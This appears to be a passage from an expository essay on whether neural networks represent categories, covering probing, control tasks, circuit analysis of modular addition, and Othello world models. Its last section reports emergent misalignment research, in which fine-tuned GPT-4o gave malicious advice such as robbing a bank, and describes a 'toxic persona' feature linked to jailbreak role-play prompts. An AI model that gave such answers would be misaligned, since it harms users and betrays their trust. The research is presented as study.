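One version used random targets, so what people can see in the images was almost useless for predicting the labels. In the other, each category always had the same target. If dogs were always labelled "cat", a network could learn the training set by recognising dogs and calling them cats, but it would be wrong about every dog in the test.

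| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories. Zhang and colleagues' networks did no better than guessing after they were trained on random labels (10% on CIFAR-10). The labels here look just as wrong to people, but the networks trained on them learned something that carried over to ordinary photographs.

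The result with fixed targets is stronger evidence than the result with random ones. In the fixed-target training set, the visible features and the unnoticed ones both predict the label. They disagree on ordinary photographs, so those photographs are the conflicting inputs. To classify 43.7% of them correctly, a network must have followed the unnoticed features in many cases where the visible ones indicated a different label. The random-target result has another possible explanation. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, Gabriel Goh found that the alterations also changed the more visible features slightly, and that a network could get a small part of its accuracy from them.

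Not every adversarial example works in this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network can learn nothing useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the unnoticed features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, because a network should be able to learn good representations from really useful features alone.

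McDowell's outsider tries to predict our moral verdicts without sharing our concerns. A network trained on these images predicts people's labels from features that people do not notice. It labels familiar photographs correctly, but a change that people would not see can reverse its answer. An outsider who predicted our verdicts on familiar cases might likewise be relying on something other than what we respond to.

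### Teaching a trained network a new task

Experimenters can also keep the inputs and change the task. The linear networks with and without a hidden layer, for example, gave the same answers about the original items, but only the one with a hidden layer extended a new fact about canaries to salmon.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general test. The researchers fine-tune a trained network, training it further on a small amount of data for a new task, and examine how it generalises. A network that has learned the structure behind its original data should treat new cases alike when that structure makes them alike.

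Vafa and colleagues take their main example from astronomy. Kepler could predict where planets would be from the geometry of their orbits. Newton explained the orbits by a force that also applies to other problems. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

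They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. When given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

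That comparison may have unfairly favored the other model. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, so it may not be possible to infer the mass from a list of positions, and the force cannot be calculated without it. The transformer may therefore have lacked part of the base. This would explain some errors in the size of the force, but not why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

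A simpler experiment avoids this difficulty. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays, but it cannot go past either end. Networks learned to predict the next move from the moves so far, and their top prediction was always legal. Vafa and colleagues then assigned each position a 0 or a 1 at random and fine-tuned the networks on a few examples to predict that digit from the moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a network that keeps track of position should give them the same digit. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.48 for treating such sequences alike, and one without that training scored 0.27. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 after the same training.

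Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks were tracking which moves were currently legal, as a proxy for position. This was enough for the original task. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so a network can avoid illegal moves without distinguishing those positions. After fine-tuning, the networks tended to give more similar answers for different positions that allow the same moves than for positions that allow different moves, as did networks trained on the board game Othello.

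A network that fails this test may still represent position internally. Its activity carries many kinds of information, and fine-tuning on a few examples of a new task may not pick out the right one. The failure shows that the network does not readily use position when it learns a new task.

### Proxies in people and animals

A network can thus apply the right labels by using a proxy pattern, so high accuracy on familiar data does not show that it has learned the pattern the category depends on. The same is true of animals. Pigeons can learn to classify medical images as accurately as human experts, but their accuracy does not show that they understand disease. In *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, Guest and Love (2019) simulated the pigeons' choices with an exemplar model that represented the images using different layers of a vision network. The simulations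 suggested that the pigeons may rely on very simple image statistics, close to the pattern of light on the retina.

People use proxies too. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that in one of Geirhos and colleagues' control experiments, people told to ignore shape and name the texture still followed shape about 70% of the time. Most people also identify birds by proxies such as wings and feathers, which are nearly always reliable, though a plucked chicken is still a bird. Since these people have acquired the category "bird", relying on a proxy does not show that a learner has failed to acquire a category.

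This reply is partly right, but people can often correct a judgment they based on a proxy. Someone who mistakes a decoy for a duck will change their mind on learning that it is made of wood, so their grasp of the category includes more than the cue they first used. The vision networks in these experiments received one picture and gave one answer, so the results do not show whether a network can make such corrections.

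Tests on altered inputs can refute the claim that a network follows a particular pattern, but they cannot show in what form the network holds the pattern it does follow. For example, they cannot distinguish the single threshold unit from the network of pairs, because both give the same output for every input. Fine-tuning can sometimes distinguish networks that give the same answers, because they may generalize differently from new training examples. But a network that represents the walker's position in one unit could learn the new task as well as one that spreads it over a hundred units.

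## Probing studies of what trained networks encode

A representation spread over a hundred units will not show in a network's answers, but it might show in the network's activations. An experimenter can run many inputs through a trained network, record the activity of one layer each time, and train a second, much smaller learner, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from that activity alone. If the probe predicts well, the activity carries information about the property.

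### Training and scoring a probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language network from 2018. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which linguists had marked each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or plural noun. For each word, the probe received the list of ELMo's activations, h, and gave every tag k a score:

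score of tag k = wₖ · h + bₖ

The probe assigned each word the tag with the highest score. Training changed only the probe's weights, wₖ and bₖ, not ELMo's. On sentences not used in training, the probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly.

This probe is linear, so each score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Some researchers prefer probes with a hidden layer, because a network might encode a property in a way that no weighted sum can detect. Most arguments for linear probes are based on what the network itself could compute from the activations. A unit in the next layer also takes a weighted sum, so a single further unit could read any yes/no property that a linear probe can. A more powerful probe might compute the property itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network.

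### What the input already determines

If a category supervenes on the input, anyone who knew the whole input could in principle tell whether the category applies. No later layer can do better than that. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the point in terms of mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the category T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activity R. If T supervenes on the input S, knowing S leaves no uncertainty about T, so the mutual information I(T; S) equals H(T), its highest possible value. The network computes R from S, which can lose information about T but cannot add any, so I(T; R) is never greater than I(T; S).

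Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is plausible when activations are real numbers. One could then recover the sentence from the activations, so they must contain all the information in the sentence. On this assumption, the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the words it receives, and a perfect probe would teach us only about English.

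In the three-feature network that detects an odd number of features, one middle unit comes on when at least one feature is present, another when at least two are, and a third when all three are. The table shows how many of the eight cases the best possible linear probe gets right.

| The probe reads | "At least two present" | "An odd number present" | "First feature present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features | 8 | 6 | 8 |
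| The middle layer | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The three features and the middle layer each contain the full 1 bit of information about whether an odd number of features is present. A linear probe on the features can do no better than a rule such as "at most one present", which is wrong for 000 and 111. A linear probe on the middle layer makes no mistakes, because the network has already counted the features. However, information about the first feature falls from 1 bit in the input to about 0.31 bits in the middle layer. The cases 100, 010 and 001 all produce the same activity there, so even the most powerful probe can identify the first feature correctly in only six of the eight cases.

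A successful probe can mislead, as the category "at least two present" shows. A linear probe with weights of 1, 1 and 1 classifies all eight cases correctly from the raw features, before any network has processed them. This probe is the same threshold unit that sorts the cases, so it has learned the category on its own. Someone who tried the probe only on the middle layer might wrongly conclude that the network had made the category readable.

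Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between finding a property in a network's activations and learning to predict it, and that anyone measuring information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They accept that a network may make information easier to extract, but point out that nobody had a satisfactory measure of ease. The number of layers in the probe is a crude measure, because a single hidden layer can compute almost anything if it is large enough. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring ease by the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations.

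Ease of extraction is more useful than the amount of information for judging whether a network represents something explicitly, as in Kirsh's account. It can differ greatly between layers even when they contain similar amounts of information.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang looked for a way to tell how much of a probe's accuracy is due to the probe. For each word in the vocabulary, they picked one of the 45 tags at random and attached it to that word in every sentence. If "run" happened to draw "adjective", it counted as an adjective everywhere. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They call this a control task, and they define a probe's selectivity as a difference:

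selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer hardly improved accuracy on the real tags, but it allowed the probe to memorise nearly all the random ones. The probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe could also memorise many of the random tags. This is less surprising given the three-feature example, where a linear probe on the raw features can fit 104 of the 256 possible categories, including many that random labelling might produce.

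Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe predict both real and random tags.

Pimentel and colleagues object that knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, so it is odd to prefer a probe because it memorises badly. They also note that a control task removes the ambiguity that makes grammar interesting. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task assigns it the same random tag in every sentence.

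A further difficulty is that each random tag is fixed by the word, just as a coin-tossed category is fixed by its features. If the activity preserves the word, it also contains enough information to determine the random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a similar objection after a puzzling result. Its method trains a prompt that gets the language model itself to name the tag. It got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested otherwise.

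These objections count against using selectivity to measure how much a network represents, but it still works well as a more modest check of whether a particular shortcut could explain a probe's success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, still presents selectivity as the standard baseline, and researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect.

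*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. To rule this out, the paper used a control that shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used information other than position.

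### Object detectors in a network that names scenes

Some of the clearest findings about internal states came from people describing single units, rather than from trained probes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a convolutional network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs. The labels named 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, but none of the objects in them. The trained network named the right scene for half of new photographs.

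Zhou and colleagues then studied individual units in five of its layers:

1. They ran 200,000 images through the network and picked out those that activated each unit most.
2. They covered a small patch of each of these images, moved the patch around about 5,000 times, and noted where it changed the unit's activation. This showed which part of the picture the unit responded to.
3. They showed online workers the relevant regions of the top 60 images and asked them to name what the regions had in common and to mark any that did not fit.

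They kept a description only if it fitted more than 75% of the regions. About 60% of units in each layer had a description that met this threshold.

In the last of these layers, which has 256 units, many units each responded to one kind of object. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Zhou and colleagues compared two explanations of why the network had units for these objects. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in a large set of scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for recognising a kind of scene. So the network seems to have developed detectors mainly for the objects that helped it recognise scenes. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, which contains many animals, had 15 units for dogs.

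If the category is "bedroom", these units represent its base features. The pattern that links beds and lamps to bedrooms lies in the later layers that combine the detectors, and Zhou and colleagues did not look for a state that represents it. If the category is "lamp", with pixels as its base, they found something close to a representation of the category, but it was split across six units. Each unit responded to a different type of lamp, like one alternative in a disjunctive commonality, and the study does not show whether any later unit combines them. No lamps were labelled in training, so the units are also good evidence that a network can learn to represent a category without being given labels for it.

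*Learning Hierarchically Structured Concepts* (Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn, 2019) summarises later work of this kind, which found colours and textures in the lower layers of vision networks, and objects and scenes in the higher layers.

Looking at the images that most excite each unit can miss some of what a network represents. In the scene network, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out other kinds of representation, such as textures or parts. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) argue in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* that this method misses whatever a layer represents by combining units. They record the activity of the whole layer and group images that produce similar profiles, even if no single unit is very active. A linear probe also avoids this limitation, because its weighted sum can include every unit in the layer.

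### Grammatical categories in language models

A part-of-speech probe can be nearly perfect without using any information about the sentence. "Dog" is almost always a noun, so a probe can tag it correctly just by recognising the word. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe can learn to match the network's activity for "walk" with the tag "verb" without linking the tag to the word's role in the sentence.

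To see how much BERT adds, Pimentel and colleagues trained separate probes on a word's identity, its fastText vector, and the activity of multilingual BERT. A fastText vector is a list of numbers that is similar for similar words and stays the same in every sentence, whereas BERT's activity depends on the surrounding words. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about English words each probe removed. The second task was to identify a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

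| The probe receives | Part of speech | Grammatical relation |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity | 82% | 70% |
| fastText vector | 89% | 78% |
| BERT activity | 94% | 90% |

Grammatical relations depend more on context than parts of speech do. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". BERT's advantage over fastText is also larger for grammatical relations. For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested. In the other six, BERT seemed to contain slightly less information, which is mathematically impossible because its activity also determines the word's identity. The probes had too little training data to extract all the information, so these estimates partly reflect the probes' limitations.

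These probes find the category. The base features of "noun" are the word and its surroundings, and the tag marks how the category applies in a particular sentence. BERT learned by filling in missing words and never had to name a part of speech, so a state from which a probe can read "noun" is not merely the network's output. The finding is therefore more informative than the split between permissible and impermissible cases in the hidden activity of Guarini's network, whose output was that distinction.

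The probe's weights define a direction in BERT's activation space along which nouns score high. They do not show the pattern that the category depends on, such as which neighbouring words make "run" a noun, or whether one mechanism handles all nouns. BERT could have different circuits for words that follow "the" and words that follow a number, and a linear probe could still give the same result.

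### Typicality in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models' internal representations have human-like categories, in which a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. They digitised the ratings from three psychological studies, by Rosch (1973 and 1975) and by McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), which together covered 1,049 items such as "robin" and "chair". They examined more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights. Because they needed access to the activations, they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

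Shani and colleagues tested for categories without training probes. They used a standard method to group the items by how close their vectors were, then compared the groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the vectors that enter each model and about 0.55 in the best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

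These figures need some caution, because an appendix to the same paper lists scores of only −0.02 to 0.29 for the input vectors. Most of these scores are above chance, but they are low enough to put the strength of the agreement in doubt.

Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that closeness and typicality ranked the items in the same order, and 0 would mean that they had no systematic relation. The table gives the results for the input vectors of six models.

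| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (text network) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The three larger models, which learned by predicting the next word, have much weaker correlations than Word2Vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector. (The captions in the paper describe the measure differently from its main text, and taken literally they would make a positive correlation a sign of disagreement. The weak correlations are weak on either reading.)

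Correlations were usually even lower in the layer whose groups best matched the human categories. For BERT-large, they were −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. One possible reason is that learning a category can make a network represent its members more similarly, as Harnad and colleagues found in networks that learned to name lines. Representing all birds similarly leaves less room for differences between robins and penguins.

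Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss most of their internal structure. They also conclude that the models compress information more efficiently than people do, since groups found in the models' representations scored better than human categories on a measure that rewards compactness. That comparison favours the models because the grouping procedure searches for compact groups, and people's categories did not arise that way.

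The typicality result is also less decisive than it looks. Comparing raw vectors avoids the risk that a trained probe learns the property itself, but it can miss a property that is easy to read. The closeness of two vectors depends on all the differences between them, so if typicality accounts for only a few, the others can obscure it. A linear probe could ignore those others. The input vectors are also a problem because the models split many words into pieces, and the average of the pieces' vectors may carry little information about the word. Splitting cannot fully explain the low correlations, though, because Gemma splits the items no more often than BERT does and its correlations are still lower.

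*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) examined how Gemma-2-9B represents possible, improbable and impossible events. It found directions in the model's activity that distinguish these kinds of event, and measured how far each sentence lay along them. These measurements predicted the proportion of people who would call an event possible better than the probabilities the model assigned to the sentences did. The categories differ from "bird" and "furniture", so this result does not contradict Shani and colleagues. But it does show that a model's activity can encode fine differences between members of a category that the model's own probabilities may not reveal.

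For closed models, researchers have to rely on answers:

- *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study that collected 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among 1,854 objects, from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models' choices fitted a space of 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related", and this space resembled the human one.
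- *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 rated words more as people do than GPT-3.5 did, though not equally on every dimension of meaning.
- *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list properties of words. On abstract words, even the best models had a correlation of only about 0.33 with people, compared with 0.91 between people.
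- *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) found that models were worse at picking out the typical member of an Italian category when people could name many members.

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies generally found typicality effects in models' behaviour, with stronger effects in models that combine pictures with text. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, also has the highest correlation in the table above. But a space reconstructed from a model's answers summarises its behaviour, not its activations.

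### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

A probe reads only the activity of one layer, so it cannot show what the rest of the network does with that activity. Suppose someone rewires the final unit of the odd-number network so that it responds only to the "at least two" unit. The network now sorts cases by whether at least two features are present. A linear probe can still read "an odd number present" from the unchanged middle layer without error, although nothing in the network uses that property any more.

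A failed probe is also inconclusive, because later layers may extract information that a linear probe cannot. The odd-number network extracts such information from the three features.

Zhou and colleagues tested which objects a network relies on by removing them from photographs one at a time, always choosing the object whose loss mattered least, until the network no longer recognised the scene. In bedrooms, the bed was among the last things left in 87% of cases, compared with 28% for the wall and 21% for the window. So the network's answer depends on the bed. But removing the bed changes the activity of every unit that responds to any part of it, including its edges and the texture of its covers. Testing whether the answer depends on a particular detector requires changing that detector while keeping the picture the same.

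## Interventions and circuit analysis in trained networks

In the network that detects an odd number of features, an experimenter can test whether the answer depends on the "at least two" unit by holding that unit at 0. The network then wrongly accepts 110, 101 and 011, so it needs the unit to reject them.

The same method reveals states that a probe can decode but that don't affect the network's output. In the rewired version of this network, switching on the "at least one" unit for the case 000 changes a probe's output to "odd number", but the network's answer stays the same.

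Researchers can remove a state (ablation), add to it (steering), or copy it from a run on one input into a run on another. If they copy the "at least two" unit's activation from a run on 110 into a run on 100, the network rejects 100, because the final unit now receives the signal that two features are present.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around after 112, as the hours on a clock wrap around after 12. In this arithmetic, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is 113 more than 7. Each of the 113 possible answers defines a category of pairs. The pairs that give 7 include 0 and 7, 1 and 6, and 100 and 20. In each category, every number comes first in exactly one pair and second in exactly one, so knowing only one number gives no clue about whether a pair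 belongs. Parity is hard to learn for a similar reason.

The main network was a single-layer transformer. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late generalisation grokking.

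Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the network adds. It places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. In the simplest version, each number a has an angle of a × 360/113 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6° and 20 is at 63.7°. These angles add up to 382.3°, which is a full turn plus 22.3°, the angle for 7.

The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines the two numbers using these identities from trigonometry:

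cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the cosine of 0 is 1. Here w is 2πk/113, and k is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle.

The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one circle, the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. When k is 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong answer scores only about 1.4.

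### Evidence that the network uses the circles

The weights that lead to the answers match this description closely. They consist almost entirely of waves at the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of their size. Nanda and colleagues also examined the ten directions in the hidden activity that these weights use, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. The predicted functions of a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variation along each direction.

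A good match could still be a by-product of some other method, so they also intervened. The next table shows the effect on the network's loss, a measure of error that is close to 0 when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |
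| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than guessing without the ten directions. Removing everything except those directions slightly improved its performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did no harm.

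Interventions during training showed that the method developed long before it affected accuracy on new pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network relied on memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its performance on the training pairs, which showed that the network increasingly relied on those frequencies. Yet its unaltered performance hardly changed on either the training pairs or the new ones. Performance on new pairs improved only afterwards, as a pressure towards small weights removed what the network had memorised.

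### Carrying out a pattern and representing it

The network has the pattern in its weights, although nobody gave it the identities or the order of the numbers. One mechanism handles every pair, which meets a requirement Martin Davies set for tacit knowledge of a rule.

The network's internal states are also readable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method as representing numbers as rotations and composing them, which seems right. The activity for each number gives its position on the circles, and later processing uses it. The ten directions give the position of the sum. They are close to the network's answer, but they encode more than whether a pair belongs to one category, such as "adds up to 7", because the network uses the same ten for all 113 categories.

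However, no one has found a state that represents the identities themselves. The network's multiplications and additions conform to them, but it cannot use them as premises or revise them, as Cummins's test for representing a rule would require. So the network represents the quantities explicitly, but the rule relating them is implicit in its weights.

Networks can also learn the same task in different ways. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some networks without attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, add without using the identities. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that simple networks with one hidden layer use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer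 transformers use far fewer. Changing the training settings could produce a different circuit too. Two networks can therefore agree on every sum but compute them differently, like the single threshold unit and the network of pairs. Nanda and colleagues' finding is about the networks they examined, although they got broadly similar results with other depths and with primes other than 113.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because networks that look different may be doing much the same thing. In networks trained on multiplication with wrap-around, researchers looked for a few frequencies but found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they used the wrong mathematical tool. When the wrap-around number is prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying numbers means adding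 their exponents. With wrap-around at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. When the network's activity is analysed by exponent, it contains only a few frequencies, and the network multiplies by adding exponents on a circle. Someone who used only the first tool might have concluded that the network had no compact representation of the pattern.

The circular method also appears outside transformers that receive symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

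### A board the network never sees

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on games of Othello and looked for a representation of the state of the board, which the network was never shown. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

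The network received each game as a list of moves, such as "A4", and learned to predict a legal next move. It had no board, no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs, which depend on all the earlier moves. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another network, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so it had not just memorised sequences.

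To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows each probe's lowest error rate across layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

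Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. A probe with a hidden layer might compute the board itself. But on the untrained network, such a probe did little better than a linear one, so training had made the board much easier to read.

Li and colleagues then edited the activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They had to edit several successive layers because later layers partly restored the original colour using information from earlier moves. If the network uses this state, its predictions should fit the altered board even though the list of moves is the same.

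They tested 1,000 positions that could arise in play and 1,000 that could not. For each, they compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted as errors any illegal moves predicted and any legal moves missed. Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the possible positions and 2.59 on the impossible ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The result for impossible positions is especially strong, because the network can't have learned what usually follows a position that never occurs.

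The edits also helped show which squares matter to each prediction. In the network trained on random games, changing the squares that made a move legal had a large effect on the move's predicted probability, while changing other squares usually had little effect. The network therefore explicitly represents the board, separately from its answer, and relies on that representation to predict moves.

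In Othello, "legal move" is a category whose base features are the colours of the squares. Li and colleagues found internal states that represent these colours and showed that the network uses the right ones to predict legal moves. They did not look for a state that represents the pattern that makes a move legal, which is that it traps a line of the opponent's discs.

The edits also don't show how the network works out the board from the moves. It could have one mechanism that handles every change of colour, or a large collection of local rules, each for particular moves and squares. Either could produce the same board and respond the same way to the edits. In later experiments by Vafa and colleagues, Othello networks learning a new task tended to treat different positions alike if those positions allowed the same moves, which suggests some caution about how much the network uses the board.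 *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) says that a world model should ideally preserve the structure of the world it maps. To meet that standard, the network's internal boards would have to change with each move as real boards do, which requires more than predicting the next move well.

The linear probes' high error rate did not settle the form of the representation either. A later study of the same network, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), reported linear representations. Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on the labels the experimenter chooses. Suppose a network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and whether that player is Black. The disc is black if both are true or neither is. No linear probe can read "black" from these two states alone, for the same reason that a single threshold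 unit cannot detect an odd number of features, but a linear probe for "belongs to the player about to move" would work perfectly.

### Persona features in language models

Othello has exact rules, so researchers know what to look for. For broad categories of behaviour in language models, they usually have to discover which internal states matter. Emergent misalignment is one such category. Jan Betley and colleagues gave it that name after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

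*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Bad car advice and bank robbery have almost nothing in common on the surface, so Wang and colleagues looked inside the model for something that connected them.

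They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer by adding together a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and their autoencoder had 2.1 million. It had trained on activity from the sort of text that GPT-4o first learned from, before any fine-tuning. They searched the features in four steps:

1. They gave 44 test questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much each feature's average activity had risen.
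2. They took the 1,000 features that had risen most and steered the original model with each of them in turn.
3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

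Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The second result is stronger evidence, because subtracting a feature should not make a fine-tuned model behave better unless that feature, or something closely related to it, was contributing to the bad behaviour. The first is weaker because a search through 1,000 features, each at a strength chosen for its effect, is likely to find some that disrupt a model in a way that produces misaligned answers.

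Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with a single feature made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. To find the sources of these features, they searched a million web documents of the kind used in training, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

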